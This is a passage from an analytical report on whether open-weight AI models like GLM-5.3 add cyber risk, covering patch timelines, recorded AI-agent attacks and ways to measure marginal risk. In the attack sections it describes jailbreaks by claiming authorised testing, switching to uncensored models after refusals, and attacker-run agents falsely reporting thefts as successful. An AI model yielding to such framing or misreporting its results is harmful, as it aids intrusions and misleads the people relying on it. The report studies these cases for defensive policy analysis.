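Changes in how companies report flaws complicate the comparison. The public record gives each entry a CVE number, but Buntz (2026) notes in *Who has access to Claude Mythos-tier models (and beyond) will redefine cybersecurity* that only three of the 271 Firefox flaws found with Mythos Preview got their own number. Mozilla used to group similar flaws it found itself under one number. It now publishes a separate advisory for each, and Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) warn in *Firefox Security & Privacy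 Newsletter 2026 Q3* that CVE counts are not a reliable measure of security.

VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 recorded flaws that Anthropic was credited with finding, and takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. At the general exploitation rate of 1.4%, attackers would have exploited about six. The low number could equally mean that the flaws were of little use to attackers or that defenders fixed them in time.

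### What a four-month head start protects

Suppose defenders get a closed model on 1 April and attackers get an open-weight model of equal ability on 1 August. For a flaw they find on the first day, defenders have four months to get a fix onto people's machines before attackers get their model, but for a flaw they find on 1 July, they have only one month.

If defenders find flaws at a steady rate during a head start of L days, and each takes T days to get from discovery to installation, the share they deal with in time is

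1 − T/L,

or zero if T is longer than L. The table uses invented but plausible repair times. The library's 150 days allow 30 to check and report a flaw, 60 to fix it and 60 for other products to adopt the new version. The industrial device's 300 days allow 120 for the supplier to produce a fix and 180 for the factory to reach its next planned shutdown.

| Software | Days from discovery to installation | Protected after a 4-month head start | Protected after a 7-month head start |
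|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud service | 10 | 92% | 95% |
| Volunteer-run library | 150 | None | 29% |
| Industrial device | 300 | None | None |

The two head starts equal the shortest and longest lags for open-weight models in AISI's July range. More recently, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3. The extra months matter for the library but not for the factory.

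Garrity's September count came less than two weeks after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, so it shows roughly how many flaws open-source projects had fixed when their head start over the model ended. The ledger marked 202 of 2,298 flaws as fixed, about 9%. Maintainers had not fixed the other 91% before the release of GLM-5.3, which is close to Mythos Preview at building exploits, though the model could not necessarily find those flaws.

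### Whether the supply of flaws runs out

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that defenders will win in the end. It says attackers had an advantage because people could find flaws that automated tools missed. An attacker could spend months looking for one such flaw, while defenders had to find them all. If a model can find every flaw a skilled person can, defenders can search all their code cheaply and eventually run out of flaws to fix.

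Firefox's record partly supports this. Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026, compared with 31 in April 2025. But Epoch AI's attack used an unpublished flaw about six months after Mozilla's big search, so the supply of flaws had not run out. Programmers also keep adding new code, so Mozilla now checks recent changes with AI.

Fixing flaws is harder to automate than finding them. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Opus 4.8 to patch six complex vulnerabilities. The models rarely closed every known route of attack without also changing how the program behaved. Often they blocked one route and left another open. The researchers chose difficult flaws, so models may do better on simple ones, but a maintainer still has to check the patches.

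### Cloud services, volunteer projects and old devices

A company that runs a cloud service can fix its own code and update its own servers, often within days. Its customers don't have to install anything, and attackers can't compare the old and new versions. An open-weight model therefore helps the company more than it helps attackers. This advantage covers only the code the company wrote. Cloud services also depend on open-source software such as Linux and PHP, and the company has to install fixes for that software as quickly as anyone else.

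Volunteer-run libraries have no such advantage, and just checking the reports can overwhelm their few maintainers. One example is curl, a data-transfer tool that many other programs use. Of 34 published reports from Anthropic, 19 did not describe vulnerabilities, six described low-severity ones and nine were awaiting assessment in November. Since late October, the project has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only if they are filed publicly. That saves the maintainers work, but attackers can read about those flaws before anyone has fixed them.

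Better reports would help maintainers. KIberblick's own scanning project checks each finding and supplies evidence that the maintainer can reproduce. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. The number of reports is tiny compared with Anthropic's, and KIberblick is describing its own service, but the fix rate suggests that many maintainers can keep up with a small number of good reports. In *Mozilla uses Anthropic's Mythos to uncover 271 bugs in Firefox 150*, Jacobs reports a warning from Firefox's technology chief, Bobby Holley, that many maintainers lack both access to the best models and time to act on what they find. Open-weight models can solve the access problem but not the shortage of time. For now they probably help attackers more with these libraries, especially where other products are slow to adopt a new version.

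Defenders are at the greatest disadvantage with old industrial devices. Owners may have to stop production to install an update, and there may be no update to install. Kumari reports that Anthropic's researchers found exploitable flaws in network-facing device software with GLM-5.3's help. Many old devices already have known flaws that nobody will patch, so a new model adds little risk for those. It adds more risk for obscure equipment that few people had the skill or patience to attack. Owners of such equipment gain little from a model that finds more flaws, and their practical defence is to disconnect the device from the internet or put a well-maintained machine in front of it.

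## What attacks with open-weight models have been recorded

Attackers have used open-weight models in several break-ins since 2025, including at least one involving GLM-5.3. Where enough detail is available, they mostly got in through weak passwords, exposed services and other ordinary mistakes. Public reports rarely establish whether an attacker ran the model privately, which matters because a developer can monitor or cut off someone who uses its online service.

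### Which cases involve an open-weight model

Journalists often call an attack "open source" because the software that directs the AI model is open source. The most common example is Artex, a free penetration-testing program that a Chinese engineer posted on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026. Artex gives tasks to AI agents and runs hacking tools for them, but it contains no model. Users connect it to a closed model such as Claude or GPT, or to an open-weight one such as GLM, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*. An attack that uses Artex may therefore not involve an open-weight model.

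The table rates the main cases on how firmly investigators identified an open-weight model, whether the attacker needed its published weights, and how much the model contributed to the attack.

| Case | Open-weight model identified? | Evidence that the attacker needed the weights | Model's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| LameHug malware, 2025 | Yes, Qwen | None | Small |
| FortiGate break-ins, February 2026 | DeepSeek, alongside Claude | None | Unclear |
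| Taiwan's government, July 2026 | No | None | Large, whichever model it was |
| Telegram apps, reported August 2026 | An unnamed uncensored model | Some | Large |
| South Korean banks, September to October 2026 | DeepSeek and GLM-5.3, alongside closed models | None | Probably large for DeepSeek, unclear for GLM-5.3 |
| Ten exposed Artex consoles, 2026 | Mostly DeepSeek | None | Large |
| ConnectWise customers, October 2026 | No | None | Unclear |
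| Russian hackers, reported November 2026 | Unnamed models | Some | Unclear |

### Early cases

In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team described LameHug, malware that hackers had emailed to Ukrainian officials. The malware sent prewritten requests to one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models through Hugging Face's API, then ran the Windows commands the model returned, which gathered documents and details about the computer. The hackers could easily have written those commands into the malware, so the model added little.

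A month later, the security company ESET announced that it had found PromptLock, ransomware that used OpenAI's gpt-oss to write its scripts. PromptLock turned out to be a research prototype from New York University, and no criminal is known to have used it.

Villager, another tool from 2025, combined DeepSeek V3 with standard hacking programs. ITPro's *This DeepSeek-powered pen testing tool could be a Cobalt Strike successor* reports that Villager was downloaded more than 10,000 times in its first months, and that the security firm Straiker warned that attackers were already using it. But the article doesn't name any victims, and the downloads could just as well have come from penetration testers.

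There is better evidence of an attack in February 2026, when a misconfigured server exposed hackers using DeepSeek and Claude together to break into FortiGate devices, according to Cyber Security News' *Hackers Leverage DeepSeek and Claude to Attack FortiGate Devices Worldwide* (2026). Companies use these devices to give staff remote access to their networks. The hackers also had stolen configuration data, so it is hard to tell how much either model helped.

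### The attack on Taiwan's government

In August 2026 the Israeli security company Dream reported what it called the first automated attack of its kind on a government. It had found 1,395 files that the attackers' system produced over four days in early July. Up to eight AI agents at once mapped 21 government systems, compromised at least 85 accounts and stole more than 2,500 personnel records, according to Tom's Hardware. Dream did not name the country, but a person who knew of the incident told the Financial Times that it was Taiwan. Taiwan's digital ministry then confirmed that AI-assisted attacks from overseas had targeted government agencies in July, and said the agencies had "handled" them (AsiaOne's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026)).

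Dream could not determine which model the attackers used. TechRadar's *World-first autonomous ‘end-to-end’ AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* refers to eight open-source models, but it seems to confuse the model with the eight agents. The agents ran on Hermes and OpenClaw, two open-source programs that let a model carry out long tasks. The attackers got past the model's safeguards by describing the intrusion as an authorised test. They would have had little reason to do that with an uncensored model, so they probably used a closed model or an unaltered open-weight one.

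The agents downloaded sample code for the government's login system and found several possible flaws in it. None of the flaws led to a confirmed break-in, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агенты самостоятельно провели 12 волн атак на госсистемы Тайваня, взломав 85 аккаунтов*, a Russian-language article based on Dream's report. The agents got in through simpler mistakes, such as passwords built from employee numbers and a service that accepted login tokens without checking their signatures. AI let the attackers try many routes quickly and switch when one failed. GLM-5.3 is better at building exploits than earlier open-weight models, but that skill does not seem to have mattered in these attacks.

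### South Korean banks and GLM-5.3

The only public case that names GLM-5.3 began about a month after Z.ai published the weights. From late September to early October 2026, an attacker stole personal data from South Korean banks. CrowdStrike traced the attacks to a server running Artex, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the main model. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks*, the attacker also used GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6, a closed model from the US company xAI, for extra sessions in Claude Code. He also asked Claude where to sell the stolen data.

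The Business Times' *China-based suspect in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools* says at least nine banks were reported as targets, and the FBI puts the number of people affected at about 67,000. It is unclear what GLM-5.3 contributed or whether the attacker ran his own copy. Claude Code can connect to other companies' models over the internet, so he could have used GLM-5.3 with it without downloading the weights. No public report appears to identify an altered copy of GLM-5.3 in a real attack.

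DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash was the main model in a campaign that breached several banks, although it had failed every task in Anthropic's harder test of exploit building. One bank had a weakness in a loan-enquiry service for brokers, and another in a system that staff used on their phones. Finding and exploiting such weaknesses evidently did not require a model as capable as GLM-5.3.

### Inside the attackers' consoles

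Check Point, an Israeli security company, found ten Artex consoles whose operators had accidentally left their databases open, which let it read their instructions and see which models they used. DeepSeek's Flash models were the most common, and only three consoles had an American model configured, according to IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026).

Ten consoles are a small sample of the 1,608 that Check Point found online. If the ten were a random selection, the share with an American model could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The ten also belonged to careless operators, who may choose models differently from careful ones. The total is also an uncertain guide to the number of attackers. Censys, an internet-scanning company, separately counted 1,465 consoles and found about 650 of them in two blocks of identically configured servers (Infosecurity Magazine's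 *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns*).

The databases show that these attacks can be cheap. One operator told the agents to steal certificates that Apple issues to app developers, which criminals can resell. The operator mostly asked for progress updates while the agents attacked ten businesses over about two weeks. The agents obtained more than 300 certificates, but only three passed all the checks needed to sign apps. Check Point estimated that the model cost $700 to $1,500, or roughly $230 to $500 per usable certificate.

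Another operator gave the agents 292 objectives in a campaign to steal cryptocurrency. The agents exchanged 400,791 messages and found serious flaws, but the operator earned nothing. Some agents reported successful thefts because a server had returned "success", although the operator's wallet was empty.

These attackers seem to care more about price than about having the most capable model. The FBI wrote in November that DeepSeek's Flash models were popular because they were cheap, capable enough, and had no visible safeguards when users described the work as penetration testing. CybersecAsia reported that TeamT5, a Taiwanese security company, had found in August that hacking groups preferred DeepSeek for similar reasons and considered Kimi K3 too expensive for wide use.

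DeepSeek usually publishes its models' weights, but these attackers may have paid for its API instead. A closed Chinese model with the same price and weak safeguards could have helped them just as much. If they used the API, DeepSeek could have blocked them.

### Attackers who changed models after a refusal

The best public evidence that an altered model helped an attacker comes from Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, a 2026 analysis of files that hackers had left behind. A Spanish-speaking hacker wanted to find flaws in small apps that run inside Telegram. He spent a lot of time trying to get the first model to help, then switched to an uncensored model, which quickly did what he wanted.

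The resulting agent found real flaws in several apps. In at least one case it copied a database with more than 1,300 users and several hundred cryptocurrency wallet records, then prepared a withdrawal. Talos does not name the uncensored model. People usually make such models by altering open weights, so an open-weight model probably made this attack easier.

Check Point saw something similar on one Artex console. Its operator used Anthropic's Opus 5.5 until the safeguards intervened, then switched to more permissive Chinese models. In both cases a refusal had some effect, but another model was available.

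The hackers might also have succeeded without switching. Talos found that most attackers got help simply by claiming to have permission, and that this worked across many models. Other attackers steal access to models. Amazon described a month-long campaign in which Artex agents collected the keys that companies use to pay for AI services and used them to fund further attacks (Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*). Stolen keys also work for closed models, so the campaign did not need an open-weight one.

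### The official warnings

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining penetration-testing software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to AI services, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*. The NCSC said the attackers exploited no new flaws, but their attacks had become faster, more persistent and cheaper. The NCSC confirmed that attackers use open models, but did not indicate how many would have used resold access instead.

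The clearest official claim about altered weights comes from an NCSC report published the same month, which says that Russian hackers adapt and retrain open-source models to meet their intelligence needs instead of building their own (ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*). Retraining a model this way usually requires its weights. The ITPro article names no model or victim, so outsiders can't judge what the retrained models achieved.

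On 5 December, the FBI warned that hackers have been using AI to attack government agencies, law enforcement and critical infrastructure since at least October, with limited human involvement. Officials increasingly suspect that hackers linked to China used Artex to break into US government systems, including an unclassified CIA system and an FBI database, according to a New York Times report cited in Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets*. US agencies have not publicly confirmed this, and China denies it. Neither the FBI's warning nor the newspaper's account identifies the AI model used.

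Reports on most of the large Artex cases also don't identify the model. Microsoft blamed a China-aligned group for an October attack on customers of ConnectWise, which makes software for managing other companies' computers. The group tried to enter more than 2,250 customer systems, and the security firm Huntress identified at least 162 that the group compromised. South Korean police arrested seven people over the theft of about 8.2 million records from more than 90 organisations. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* describes both cases without saying which model was used. They shouldn't be counted as attacks with open-weight models unless the model is known, even though they are the kind of attack that people most fear from such models.

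### Attacks that nobody sees

Attacks using closed models are probably overrepresented in the public record, because the models' developers can see how people use them. In 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on its service and traced it to Chinese state-sponsored hackers who were using Claude Code for espionage. If the hackers had run an open-weight model on their own servers, no AI company could have noticed the activity this way.

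Victims can see some signs of an automated attack, such as thousands of rapid requests, but these don't reveal which model is behind it. Investigators mostly learn that from attackers' mistakes. CrowdStrike found the bank hacker's files in folders open to the internet, and Amazon's decoy servers received requests that contained the agents' records. Talos studied logs that programs such as Claude Code keep on the computers where they run. A hacker who secures the server and deletes the logs may leave no evidence of which model was used.

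Suppose investigators identify the model in a share d_c of attacks with closed models and a share d_p of attacks with privately run ones. If they record O_c and O_p such attacks, the true ratio of private to closed use is

(O_p / O_c) × (d_c / d_p).

For example, suppose there were 200 attacks with closed models and 200 with private ones. If investigators identified the model in 20% of the attacks with closed models but only 2% of those with private models, the record would contain 40 of the former and four of the latter. Private models would seem to be used a tenth as often. Nobody knows the real detection rates, so the formula shows the direction of the bias but can't correct for it.

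The record also probably misses the most skilled attackers. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) notes that capable hackers leave far fewer traces in open forums than inexperienced ones. They are also better able to run a large model privately and retrain it. The lack of a public case involving an altered GLM-5.3 is therefore weak evidence that nobody has used one.

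Misuse can also go unreported when the model runs on a company's servers. DeepSeek or a hosting company may be able to see attackers' requests, but outsiders learn about them only if the company looks for misuse and publishes what it finds.

### The April forecasts

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, the company and several commentators warned of what could happen if attackers got a model like it, and Lambert later collected some of these warnings. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states obtained Mythos. Anthropic wrote that if such capabilities spread, the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, expected attackers to have zero-days for nearly all software and predicted chaos.

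In early October, Lambert argued that events were proving such warnings wrong. More than a month had passed since Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which he considered about as capable as Mythos, and he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He thought an open-weight Mythos in April would have led to more attacks, but that this would have been more of an acceleration than a sudden jump in risk. In his view, advocates of restriction had in effect predicted that current open-weight models would cripple computer infrastructure, and people could now check whether that was happening.

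A wave of bad news followed, which some people called "Black October". Researchers disclosed critical flaws in PHP and in GitLab, a service where programmers store code. The cryptocurrency exchange Binance suspended withdrawals over a suspected theft of billions of dollars, and the Wall Street Journal reported that incident responders were overstretched. On 30 October, Lambert wrote that he still largely held his view but was nervous about it. He now gave more credit to people who had warned of a new period of instability, and said that whether "fine" was the right word depended on how much instability one had expected.

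The October incidents do not show that the April warnings were right. Lambert links none of them to an open-weight model, and he points out that cryptocurrency companies have been hacked for years. Many of the disclosures came from people who were looking for flaws to fix. By early December, no recorded attack with an identified open-weight model had caused anything close to the breakdown that Wiblin and Mowshowitz feared.

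But GLM-5.3 was not a full test of their warnings either. They warned about attackers getting Mythos in April, before most defenders had a comparable model. GLM-5.3's weights came out almost five months later, after Mozilla and others had used Mythos to fix hundreds of flaws, and the model did only about half as well as Mythos Preview on ExploitGym. We would expect little damage from GLM-5.3 if the warnings were exaggerated, but also if they were right and the delay helped. Anthropic's forecast is even harder to test, because Anthropic said only that the damage "could" be severe.

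Lambert's first assessment also came very early. A criminal can try a new model within a month, but investigators may need much longer to discover a quiet break-in and work out how it happened.

### What would show marginal risk

To measure a release's marginal risk, investigators have to estimate how much harm would have occurred without it. Comparing the number of attacks before and after the release is a poor way to do that.

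The NCSC saw attacks rise from September 2026, but the rise is hard to attribute to any one cause because so much changed in the second half of the year. Artex appeared in July, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in late August. Better closed models also came out, and researchers disclosed far more flaws than usual. Artex alone might explain much of the rise, because it made several existing models easier to use for hacking. Reports may also have increased because more people were looking for AI in attacks.

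A fairer comparison would separate attacks that needed a newly built exploit from those that used stolen or weak passwords, because GLM-5.3 should affect the first kind more. If exploit-based attacks grew much faster than password attacks soon after the weights were released, that would suggest attackers had a new capability, but not necessarily that it came from an open-weight model. Investigators would still need to find that attackers used GLM-5.3 in a good share of the cases.

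They could also repeat real attacks. When they recover an attacker's instructions and tools, they could run the same attack on a copy of the victim's system with GLM-5.3, with older open-weight models, and with closed models that have their safeguards on. Suppose GLM-5.3 succeeds in a share p₁ of attempts and the best alternative in a share p₀. Then the share of GLM-5.3's successes that depend on its release is roughly

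(p₁ − p₀) / p₁.

With success rates of 60% and 45%, that would be a quarter. The alternatives should include whatever the attacker could realistically get. Help Net Security's *AI used to help plan the break-in, now it's doing the break-in* (2026) lists commercial models, stolen access, AI tools sold to criminals, and open models that attackers run themselves. A closed model whose provider keeps records may not be a realistic alternative for an attacker who needs secrecy, even if it can do the work.

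The Telegram case comes closest to this kind of evidence, because the same hacker tried two models for the same purpose. It shows that a model that does not refuse was more useful, but not whether a more capable one would have helped further. The Artex consoles suggest that many criminals gained little from GLM-5.3, since they were content with cheaper DeepSeek models. If so, delaying GLM-5.3 would have done little to stop them.

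These attackers seem to have chosen models that were cheap and willing to help, but developers and governments mostly test how well a new model builds exploits. A cheap model with modest hacking skills could therefore add more risk than they would expect from its test scores, because criminals can use it to attack far more targets for the same money.
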